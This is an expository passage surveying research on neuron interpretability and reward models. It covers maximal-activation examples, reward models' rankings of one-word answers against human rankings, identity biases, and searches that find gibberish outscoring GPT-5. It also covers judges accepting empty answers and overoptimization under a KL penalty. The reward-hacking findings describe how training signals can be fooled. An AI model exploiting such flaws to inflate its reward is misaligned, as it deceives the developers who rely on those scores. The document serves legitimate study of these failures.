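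Two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was top-scoring or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-scoring sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. They also both found patterns in 82% of the sets that scored highest along random directions in BERT's embedding space, so a pattern in a neuron's top-scoring sentences is not good evidence on its own that the neuron detects a concept. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

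Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, so the top sentences from different collections come from different regions. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction often have something in common, even if the direction itself means nothing. Finally, annotators sometimes see patterns that are not there.

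The random directions were an important control because a researcher who examined only neurons would have found the 80% figure convincing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that the field needs more such controls. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, several methods for interpreting neural networks can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

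### A more favourable view of neurons

By late 2026, some researchers had become much more optimistic about interpreting individual neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, and about 7% more have two related ones. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activations count separately.) Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that many examples seem unrelated because of a limitation of the tools. For instance, a neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to have other functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it considered only the preceding text.

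*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a prompt about password-cracking software and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection is that the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name.

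In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron might still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't show that each neuron has only one concept.

These results also don't show that Bolukbasi and colleagues were wrong, partly because the studies use "neuron" in two senses. Their BERT study examined the individual numbers in the model's final representation of a sentence. The newer work examines units inside the model's layers. Each unit adds a multiple of its own fixed list of numbers to the model's running state. Thompson and colleagues studied this second kind of unit and still found one they could not interpret.

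Newer evidence of mixed neurons comes from *DUNE* (2026), which describes one in a small Gemma 3 model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. That model has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, so this finding and the one for Qwen3-32B could both be right. In an online reply to Cammarata, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) announced a study to test the 90% figure but had not yet carried it out.

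Cammarata notes that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts. The Titanic neuron's strong activations concern the ship, while its weak ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) offer a reason to give a neuron's top examples more attention than its full range. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of what a neuron contributes therefore seems to come from its strong activations.

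That argument does not carry over to reward models, whose highest-scoring strings may have no bearing on how they choose between competent answers.

Tigges and colleagues also tested their understanding of neurons by having AI agents describe them in ordinary language, then using the descriptions to write new text. For these neurons, exaggerating the concept that explained the typical examples was enough to activate them more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence for the descriptions than a list of top examples, because a wrong description would probably have failed the test. But some unreadable string might still score higher.

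### What readability shows

The readability of a scorer's maximal example does not reliably show whether the scorer has learned a human concept or something alien.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) took ordinary prompts, had a language model generate 100 documents from each, and searched for new prompts that made those documents as probable as possible. The new prompts looked incoherent but affected the model in much the same way as the originals. They matched the originals' effect more closely than prompts that GPT-4 wrote after seeing the documents. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2025) examined machine-generated prompts like these and found that the last token is often intelligible and has a strong effect. Many of the others are keywords loosely related to the output, or filler that one can replace with unrelated tokens. Some tokens do nothing, probably because the search had a fixed number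 of positions to fill, so part of the strangeness comes from the search.

People can also understand text that isn't fluent. In *ADAPT* (2026), three raters judged prompts that GCG had found, without any fluency constraint, for 60 internal features of a language model. Prompts with higher activations were generally easier to interpret (correlation 0.645), and nearly all of those with the highest activations made sense to the raters. For these features, at least, an unreadable prompt was often a sign that the search had not gone far enough.

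A fluency constraint rejects unreadable candidates whatever the scorer has learned, so a result can be readable because of the search rather than the scorer. Thompson and colleagues found that their prompts became easier to understand when they measured fluency with a larger language model, even though the neuron under study was the same. In *ContextBench* (2025), a language model also helps to rewrite the prompts, so some of the good English comes from that model.

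The clearest evidence comes from another experiment by Thompson and colleagues, who ran EPO on 350 random directions in Pythia's internal state. Nobody had reason to think these directions stood for concepts. EPO found higher scores than a scan of 100 million tokens of real text when fluency was not limited, and slightly lower scores when it was. When the researchers accepted scores three standard deviations below the maximum, the prompts were about as fluent as ordinary text. EPO can therefore return a readable "best example" of a direction that may not stand for any concept.

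## Which short answers do reward models rate highest?

Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine came from the top twenty on the leaderboard of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The tenth was the leading model with 2 billion parameters. Four used Google's Gemma 2 as their base model (the language model that a developer turns into a reward model), and six used a version of Llama 3. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, twice as many as Llama's.

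Although these vocabularies include word fragments, emoji, pieces of computer code and control tokens, eight models gave their highest score to a form of "love", one to "LIFE" and one to "freedom". People might well give any of these answers, so the highest-rated answers differ little from typical ones.

Odder answers rank just below the top. GRM-Gemma2-2B ranked "felicity" just behind "LOVE", and the adjective "miraculous" above the noun "miracle", although the question asks for a thing. Its top ten included "sonder", a word the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid and complex as one's own. GRM-Llama3.2-3B, from the same developer, ranked "freedom" above "LOVE" and gave high scores to "imagination" and "opportunity". GRM-Llama3-8B, a third model from that developer, ranked an end-of-text control token second and ".Nullable", a fragment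 of code, sixth.

"Sonder" also shows how the vocabulary limits the search. It is a single token in Gemma's vocabulary but not in Llama's, so it disappears from the rankings when the researchers restrict them to tokens that both share. A one-token search of a Llama-based model would miss the word even if the model would score it highly.

The lowest-scoring tokens for GRM-Gemma2-2B included words for murder and sexual violence, "Hitler", profanities and slurs. It makes sense to rank most of these last as answers for the greatest thing ever, but a plural noun for Black people was also among the lowest. For GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly code fragments, with ".assertFalse" in last place, but "homosexuals" came second to last.

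### Comparison with human rankings

Christian and colleagues used data from EloEverything to see how people would rank such answers. The website shows visitors two items from Wikipedia, asks which they rank higher, and turns the choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. The data covered 7,530 items and about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users. The reward models scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

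The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, τ was 0.29 between a model's ranking and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two models' rankings. Ignoring ties, a model's ranking therefore matched the human ranking on about 65 pairs in 100 and another model's ranking on about 78. Random rankings would match on about 50.

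Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first as the greatest thing ever. GRM-Llama3-8B ranked "Sports bra" first, and another model chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. People put "Universe" first, while its average rank across the models was 320th, which is still in the top 5%. The models differed much more from people on "Electronics" (78th for people and 3,966th for the models) and "Human sexual activity" (45th and 5,913th).

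Agreement was weaker at the bottom of the human ranking than at the top, with a τ of 0.08 for people's lowest 100 items and 0.19 for their highest 100. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models placed it substantially higher.

The human ranking is an imperfect standard. EloEverything's users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures that weren't given to the models, and "Which do you rank higher?" is a vaguer question than the one the models got. Some items had thousands of comparisons and others only six. There is no data on individual users, so nobody can work out how well two groups of users would agree with each other, which makes it hard to tell how bad 0.29 is.

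### Words for groups of people

A low score for a group's name doesn't by itself show that a model undervalues the group, because any group's name, such as "Germans", would be an odd answer to the question. When Christian and colleagues added each token's scores as the "best" and the "worst" thing ever, the lowest totals for GRM-Gemma2-2B included words for Jewish, Black, Asian and gay people, but also "Germans" and "whites", so some of the effect seems to apply to group names in general. A developer would also want a group's name to score low as the "worst thing ever".

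The human ranking is stronger evidence. People ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of 7,530, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that words for minority groups are overrepresented in the rejected answers in preference data, because many of those answers are hateful. A model could then learn to penalise the word itself, as some toxicity detectors do. The researchers couldn't confirm this because developers document their training data poorly.

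Studies of complete answers suggest that the direction of such effects depends on the data. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on several sets of comparisons and then put a short statement of identity before otherwise identical answers. A model trained on legal advice from the website Reddit rated an answer higher with "I am a woman." at the start than without it 98.8% of the time. Putting that sentence before the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points. Across the Reddit data, "I am black." tended to raise scores more than "I am white." In models trained on Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written answers, any such statement tended to lower the score, and answers beginning "I am white." usually scored higher than those beginning "I am black."

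Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, scored each answer under two requests that differed only in the person's race or gender. The tasks, such as cooking instructions, were ones where this detail should make no difference. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored the same answer higher under the "white" request in 69.0% of comparisons, and under the "male" request in 73.8%.

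Most of that difference would not affect a policy, because the average shift of about 0.24 points applies to all answers to a request, and training compares only answers to the same request. But answers also scored slightly higher under the request the policy had written them for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This could teach a policy to tailor its answers to a person's race or gender when neither is relevant.

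### "Best" is not the opposite of "worst"

Christian and colleagues compared answers to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" with answers to the same question about the worst thing. Many tokens were bad answers to both questions and a few were good answers to both, though one might expect a good answer to one to be a bad answer to the other. "Depends" and "subjective" suit either question because they avoid answering it. The table shows the top token for four models under three rankings.

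| Reward model | Greatest thing | "Best" score plus "worst" score | "Best" score minus "worst" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | LOVE | opinion | happy |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | freedom | debated | kindness |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | LOVE | EXISTS | pizza |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | LIFE | disputed | Happiness |

Subtracting the "worst" score removes whatever makes a token a good answer to any question, so the last column is arguably closest to what people mean by a good thing. In that column, GRM-Llama3-8B ranks "pizza" first, with "laughter", "bacon" and "chocolate" also near the top.

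The wording of the question also affected how much a word's emotional tone changed its score. The researchers used a dictionary that rates the tone of words from −5 to 5. When the question asked for the greatest thing, a one-point difference in tone changed the score more among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. When it asked for the worst thing, the same difference had a larger effect among negative words on average, but only five models showed this pattern.

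People behave somewhat similarly. When one holiday has striking advantages and drawbacks and another is average in every way, people tend to pick the striking one both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters for the better answer, as developers usually do, may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. Testing this would require training a model on data from raters asked to pick the worse answer.

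Common words also tended to score higher. The link was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Christian and colleagues compare it to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have often encountered. But positive words are more common in English, and after the researchers controlled for tone, the link remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", while the number for "worst" rose to eight. Frequency clearly doesn't determine which word scores highest, since rare words like "felicity" and "sonder" ranked high.

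### Longer answers become ungrammatical

Christian and colleagues then searched for longer answers using GCG, the gradient-guided search that swaps one token at a time, but only on GRM-Gemma2-2B. With two or three tokens, the best answers to the original question included "\*\* LIFE." and "\*\* LOVE \*\*" (chatbots use the asterisks to mark bold type). "\*\* LOVE \*\*" scored 9.05, while one of the tokens for "LOVE" had scored 4.56 on its own. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose the version with asterisks about 99% of the time, which is hard to believe.

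The researchers also searched for answers longer than one word, starting from a row of x's. The highest-rated answer they found for the best thing ever was "Ultimate answer & undervalued: \*\* authentic Love.\*\* Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" For the worst thing ever, one of the top answers ended "This famous response WINS!" Both answers have features people like, such as warmth, emphasis and confidence, but neither is a sensible reply.

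The highest-rated answer therefore became less typical as the search allowed longer strings. At one token it was a word that a person might choose, and at about twenty it was a string that nobody would write. This pattern comes from one small model and a few searches. The lowest-scoring long strings were mostly code fragments. The word "Jews" appeared in low-scoring short strings for both the greatest and the worst thing ever, consistent with the single-token results.

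Christian and colleagues acknowledge that one-token answers are hard to interpret, and they did not formally test the framing effects or the comparison with people on longer answers. They also studied the reward models in isolation. In training, a policy would rarely produce most of these tokens, and the KL penalty would discourage it from producing them more often. It is also unclear what ranking an ideal reward model should give, since it has to combine the preferences of many people who disagree.

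### What the base model contributes

The researchers first took the contrast between the two small GRM models' lowest-rated tokens as a sign that one had learned more from training for harmlessness and the other from training for helpfulness. In a later paper, they noted that the developer had used the same preference data for both. The contrast more likely comes from the models' different base models.

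The first study found limited evidence for this. The base model alone explained 27% of the variance in how similar the ten models' rankings were, but it explained little additional variance once the researchers accounted for the models' places on the RewardBench leaderboard.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the same ten models with 54 versions of the question. They compared two groups of words from a dictionary that psychologists developed, instead of looking only at the top tokens. Words of *agency* concern individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and words of *communion* concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

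For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. The pattern reversed for negative questions. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. If both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

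The difference also appeared in the ten highest-scoring tokens, which for a Gemma-based model included, on average, five words of communion and none of agency. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3, so even these models had more words of communion than of agency in their top ten.

The researchers found the same split in the language models themselves, both before and after the companies trained them to follow instructions. Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively high probabilities to words of agency, and Gemma 2 2B to words of communion.

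To find the words on which the two language models differ most, they rearranged the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to give the reward that would turn a starting model q into a policy p. Up to a constant, it is

r(answer) = β × [log p(answer) − log q(answer)]

One can apply this to any two language models, even if neither came from the other, and ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. But the raw formula can give large values to tokens that neither model would use. If q gives a token a probability of 10^−12 and p gives it 10^−8, the difference in logarithms is 9.2, compared with 3.9 for a word whose probability rises from 1% to 50%. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each difference by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the 9.2 to almost nothing.

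As a test, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the weighted formula recovered all ten. When they used it to compare Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" was the token that most favoured Llama and, apart from a formatting mark, "Love" was the token that most favoured Gemma. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they tried, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

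### How much data it takes to wear the difference down

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference training removes the difference by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "decision". In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, about 100,000 comparisons were needed to offset the difference.

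That figure may not apply to other base models. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the gap remained after 106,000 comparisons. The two small GRM models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developer had used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences. The contrast between "love" and "freedom" in the first study may therefore be larger than ordinary training would produce.

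The top token was much less predictable than the averages over groups of words. After training on the 77,000 comparisons, the Gemma-based model scored "Wonder" highest as an answer to the "greatest thing" question, and the Llama-based model scored "groot" highest. The Qwen-based model's top answer was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of "MERCHANTABILITY", which appears in capitals in the warranty disclaimers of software licences. "Sonder" ranked first in the Gemma-based model after only 1,000 of 9,578 training steps, so its high rank may have come from Gemma rather than from the preferences in the comparisons.

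Kumar and colleagues concluded instead that the preference data was the main source of the biases. Their base models responded to statements of identity in different ways, but after training on only about 10,000 Reddit comparisons per forum, they all favoured "I am a woman." and most often "I am black." However, they tested the base models differently, by asking each one which of two answers was better instead of reading a score.

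Both conclusions could be right. The Reddit comparisons may consistently favour personal statements, in which case any model trained on them would learn that pattern. Few comparisons require a choice between freedom and love, so training may leave the base model's ranking of such words mostly unchanged. If so, the base model will influence the highest-rated example most when the preference data contains little relevant to it.

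### Describing a reward model in words

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI started from ordinary answers instead. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, they looked for a rubric, or list of grading criteria, that would reproduce a reward model's choices. Their method, Argo, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write rubrics. A second language model, the judge, applies each rubric to pairs of answers. The rubric-writing model gets more reward the closer the judge's preference probabilities are to the reward model's. The researchers also use earlier attempts to revise the rubric-writing model's instructions.

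They applied Argo to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT's users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first model put relevance and concrete results ahead of accuracy, and usable content was "highly valued" even with minor inaccuracies. It also favoured answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident. The rubric for the experts' model favoured short, direct answers and penalised invented details. Some of this contrast may arise because the two groups also saw different questions and answers.

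In another test, Argo described a reward model that compared the appearance of web pages. The rubric gave more weight to content, layout and typography than to whether a page worked. In one pair, the reward model chose the better-looking page even though its buttons were broken.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as the styles of particular language models. A search over single words could not have found these biases because they need longer answers to show up. For example, a single word can't be too long or accept a false premise.

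Argo has the opposite weakness. It matches the reward model's choices between pairs of answers that a chatbot might give, so mentioning a rare word or code fragment that almost never affects those choices doesn't improve a rubric. The judge is also a language model that understands the criteria, so it would probably reject the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers if the rubric asked for relevance. The rubric would then look like a reasonable description of the reward model, even though the reward model's highest-rated answer is nonsense.

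The description is incomplete even on ordinary pairs. Its held-out accuracy was about 76% for the model trained on typical users' preferences, compared with 50% for guessing. Rubrics trained directly on the users' choices reached about 64%, probably because individual choices are noisier than the reward model's scores. Sodhi and colleagues caution that one rubric may be too coarse for varied tasks, and that editing a criterion may not change a trained policy as intended.

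High agreement also doesn't prove that the reward model uses the criteria in the rubric. If confident answers are usually longer, a rubric about confidence could match a model that mainly responds to length. *RewardExplainer* (2026) deals with this by keeping only explanations that pass counterfactual tests, which check whether changing the named feature affects the reward model's preference. It used 50 pairs of answers to identify six features that a policy might exploit, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

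## Can nonsense outscore a good answer?

Nonsense can outscore a good answer by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to write text that a reward model would score highly, with one change to the usual process. Before scoring, a table replaced each token the language model wrote with another token, so a fluent answer reached the reward model as a jumble. Because the table never changed, the language model could gradually learn which of its own tokens led to high scores after the replacement. This required the reward model's scores but no access to its internals.

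The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 requests from real chatbot conversations and tested it on 100 others, with eight responses to each. Their main target was the Llama-based Skywork model that came first in the RewardBench 2 comparison. They also attacked a Qwen-based model from the same developer and tried two replacement tables on each model. "Share above GPT-5" below is the percentage of responses that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same request.

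| Text | Llama-based model: average score | Share above GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: average score | Share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Gibberish, first table | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second table | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |

One request was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The response repeated strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. The Llama-based model scored this response 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. Yet the same model had picked the on-topic answer 98.4% of the time in the part of RewardBench 2 that tests this ability. Malik and colleagues took the benchmark's answers from 20 language models and from people, so even the off-topic ones were ordinary prose.

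The 800 successes out of 800 with the second table probably reflect fewer than 800 separate faults. Averaged across requests, the lowest of the eight scores was 42.78 and the highest was 44.54, which suggests that the generator had converged on one kind of string and produced it nearly every time. The two reward models aren't independent either, since their developer trained both on the same collection of comparisons. The two tables led to scores ten points apart on the Llama-based model, so the first search clearly stopped well short of the maximum, and the second may have too.

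### Strangeness alone earns nothing

The reward model does not give high scores to just any unfamiliar text. None of the random strings, which were 2,048 tokens drawn with equal probability from the whole vocabulary, outscored GPT-5 on the Llama-based model. The generator's responses before training scored even lower on average. With the second table, they averaged −18.15, and about 1% of them beat GPT-5. The later rise of 62 points came entirely from changes in what the generator wrote.

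Most gibberish gets a low score, and the search found rare exceptions. A policy that drifted into gibberish at random would therefore usually lose reward.

In a second control, Zhang and colleagues took the responses from the first table, cut them short at intervals of 256 tokens, and scored what was left with the Llama-based model. The shortest pieces had negative average scores, and the averages for longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. At 1,792 tokens the average was about 7, well below GPT-5's 17.48. At the full 2,048 tokens it jumped above 30.

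Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on length. But the last 256 tokens might contain something that raises the score by itself, and scoring those tokens alone would have helped distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, the high score is not a sum of small bonuses for each odd fragment, as one would expect from a simple preference for long answers. The generator was scored only on whole responses, so it was not trained to make the beginnings score well. A search limited to 20 tokens, like the one for the "greatest thing" answers, would have missed these strings.

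### What a lead of 26 points would mean

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gibberish's average lead of 43.78 − 17.48 = 26.30 points in the second table implies odds of e^26.30, or about 260 billion to one, that a person would prefer it. The first table's lead of 16.16 points gives about 10 million to one. On the Qwen-based model, the leads are 8.74 and 6.69 points, or about 6,200 and 800 to one. The formula correctly puts GPT-5's answers ahead of random tokens, at odds of more than a billion to one.

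*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports training these models on 26 million comparisons, using only the Bradley–Terry objective. If the odds really were 260 billion to one, a collection 10,000 times as large would contain about one exception. Training nevertheless does little to prevent such a lead. When the model already ranks a pair correctly by 10 points, the loss is about 0.00005, and widening the lead to 26 points barely changes it.

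In the first stage of their work, the developers looked for weak spots by repeatedly finding comparisons that the current model got wrong, retrieving similar ones from a large pool, and having language models label those, with human-checked examples as a guide. The pool came from public collections of preference data, so it could reveal weaknesses on the kinds of answers people had already compared, but it probably contained nothing like the gibberish.

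### Nonsense to whom?

Language models can sometimes read "gibberish", meaning text that people can't read. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for noisy strings from which a language model could reconstruct a given passage. The strings look like shuffled words mixed with code and punctuation. Five models not used in the search, including GPT-4o, then answered questions about invented facts in the passages. On average, they were right 80% of the time with the noisy strings and 98% with the originals. When the researchers instead shuffled a passage's words and inserted special characters, accuracy was 54%, so the search had preserved meaning that this simpler scrambling lost.

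It seems unlikely that the "BrowserAnimationModule" string scored highly with the Skywork models because it contains a decent story in a form people can't read. Zhang and colleagues did not test for this, though asking a language model to translate the strings would be a start. Duan and colleagues began with a passage's own words and selected for strings that kept its meaning, while the gibberish search selected only for a high score. If the string did have a hidden meaning, the reward model would be wrong about its readability rather than its content. There would still be a gap between the string's score and its usefulness, because a person who asked for a story couldn't read it.

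### Readable answers with inflated scores

Readable text can also get a score it doesn't deserve. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs, 2024), a study posted on an online forum, examined a preference model with about 7 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Riggs used six that Jannik Brinkmann had trained, each with about 32,000 features. Riggs took the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score differences, estimated how much each feature affected the score, and switched off the most important features to check the estimates.

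Some of the features lowered the score when an answer contained a web address or the words "I don't know". Others raised it when an answer contained polite phrases or admitted that the user was right. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised its score, although nobody had thanked the assistant. Riggs also combined such phrases by hand into a single high-scoring completion.

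In the discussion below the post, a reader traced the penalty on web addresses to the training data. In 940 comparisons, only the rejected answer contained a web address, and in 199, only the preferred answer did. Penalizing web addresses therefore orders 83% of those pairs correctly. This rule helps predict these choices, but it also ranks a reply with the link someone asked for below an irrelevant remark about Paris.

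The same reader suggested that the hand-made examples might show only that the model fails on unusual inputs, and that it might judge ordinary answers more subtly. Riggs agreed that this probably explained the "Thank you" case, since the assistant in the training data probably never used the phrase that way. The preference model was also weak by 2024 standards, and switching off features never accounted for the whole difference in score. Still, the answers whose scores it inflated are much closer to typical ones than the gibberish is, since the answer with the odd thanks still tells the reader that the capital is Paris.

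### Language models as judges

A developer can prompt a general-purpose language model to compare two answers or check one against a reference solution, instead of training a reward model. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built such a system from a Qwen model that consults checklists and runs tools before it decides. It scored 85.0 on RewardBench 2, narrowly ahead of the Llama-based Skywork model, which scored 84.1.

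Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how well such judges do on ordinary answers, using about 541,000 judgments by 21 models, including the leading ones of April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with verdicts from human experts, the judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of pairs. Norman and colleagues prefer a measure that corrects for lucky agreement, Cohen's kappa:

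κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest value on MT-Bench was 0.51, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose raw agreement was 85%. Chance agreement probably doesn't fully explain the gap between these figures, because it would have to be 69%, far too high for a test with a balanced mix of three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie). The 85% leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie. Kappa probably includes them, so much of the judges' difficulty may be in recognising when two answers are equally good.

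The judges differed more on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, with kappa ranging from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some judges also favoured an answer for its position. An unbiased judge that sees every pair in both orders should choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B deviated from that by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 12, even though both gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again. The familiar preference for longer answers had almost disappeared, with a correlation between length and verdict of about 0.01 or less for every judge.

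These errors are moderate, but we can infer little from them about answers that no competent writer would submit. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that judges given a reference solution sometimes accepted answers with no content. On one set of questions, the average acceptance rate ranged from below 1% for OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 to 66% for Llama 3 70B. The yes-or-no format limits the damage because an empty answer can tie with a correct one but can't beat it, whereas a reward model's scores have no ceiling.

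### Why ordinary training might not get there

Zhang and colleagues designed their search to move outside natural language, and they turned off the KL penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting point. Their result shows which strings the reward model would reward, but not whether a policy in ordinary training would ever write them.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a rough idea of how much the penalty matters. If a gibberish string and a normal answer are both 2,048 tokens long, the reward raises the string's log-probability relative to the answer's by 26.3/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model assigns the string's tokens probabilities that are, on average, 100 times lower than those of the answer's tokens, the string's log-probability starts out lower by 2,048 × log 100, or about 9,400. The string then becomes more probable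 than the answer only if β is below about 0.003. Repetitive gibberish is easier to predict, so the true factor may be much smaller than 100. With a factor of 2, the threshold rises to about 0.019.

A policy also has to find the string. Ordinary training starts from fluent answers and needs scores to rise along the way, but random tokens and the beginnings of the gibberish both score below GPT-5's answers. Scores therefore probably drop between good prose and high-scoring nonsense. The replacement table let the generator avoid this drop by starting on the nonsense side.

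Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared deliberate search with excessive training in a simulated setting, where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. Their search, which kept to text a language model would write, found overrated answers for 99% to 100% of requests. A policy they trained for three times the optimal number of steps produced them for about 8%, and many of its answers were good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. But Zhao and colleagues discovered the empty answers without searching for them, because the policy in one of their ordinary training runs had collapsed into writing them.

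## What happens when a language model is trained to raise the score?

The language model's answers usually improve at first. With enough optimisation pressure they get worse again, although the score keeps rising. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed both stages with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, varying the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and paid people to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. People liked the summaries from lightly optimised policies better than the starting model's. Under stronger pressure people liked them less, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people rejected.

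### How the penalty works

To apply the usual objective (average reward minus β times the KL divergence) to one answer at a time, Stiennon and colleagues replaced the reward model's score, r(answer), with

R(answer) = r(answer) − β × [log p(answer) − log q(answer)]

As before, p is the policy and q is the starting model, so the part in brackets averages out to the KL divergence.

The part in brackets is a sum over the answer's tokens. A token adds 0 if both models give it the same probability, and 6.2 if the policy gives it a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gave it 0.001. With β at 0.05, that second token lowers the reward by 0.31 points, and a hundred like it lower it by 31. A policy can therefore gain from a long run of unusual tokens only if the reward model scores the result very highly. This keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model saw in training. The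 penalty also discourages giving the same answer every time, because p(answer) would then be close to 1.

The KL penalty does much less to stop a habit that involves only a few tokens and can leave the rest of each answer ordinary. Suppose a reward model adds half a point to any answer with a certain opening. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a mild preference, with people choosing the answer with that opening 62% of the time over an otherwise equal one. If the starting model uses the opening in one answer in a thousand and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.05, the best policy under the penalty uses it in about 96% of answers, because the odds rise by a factor of e^(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000.

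### Measuring the peak

Tracing the rise and fall in detail takes many human comparisons, which are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. The researchers used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

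Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's average gold reward to 0. Two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the answers improve at first, and b sets how fast the improvement is lost.

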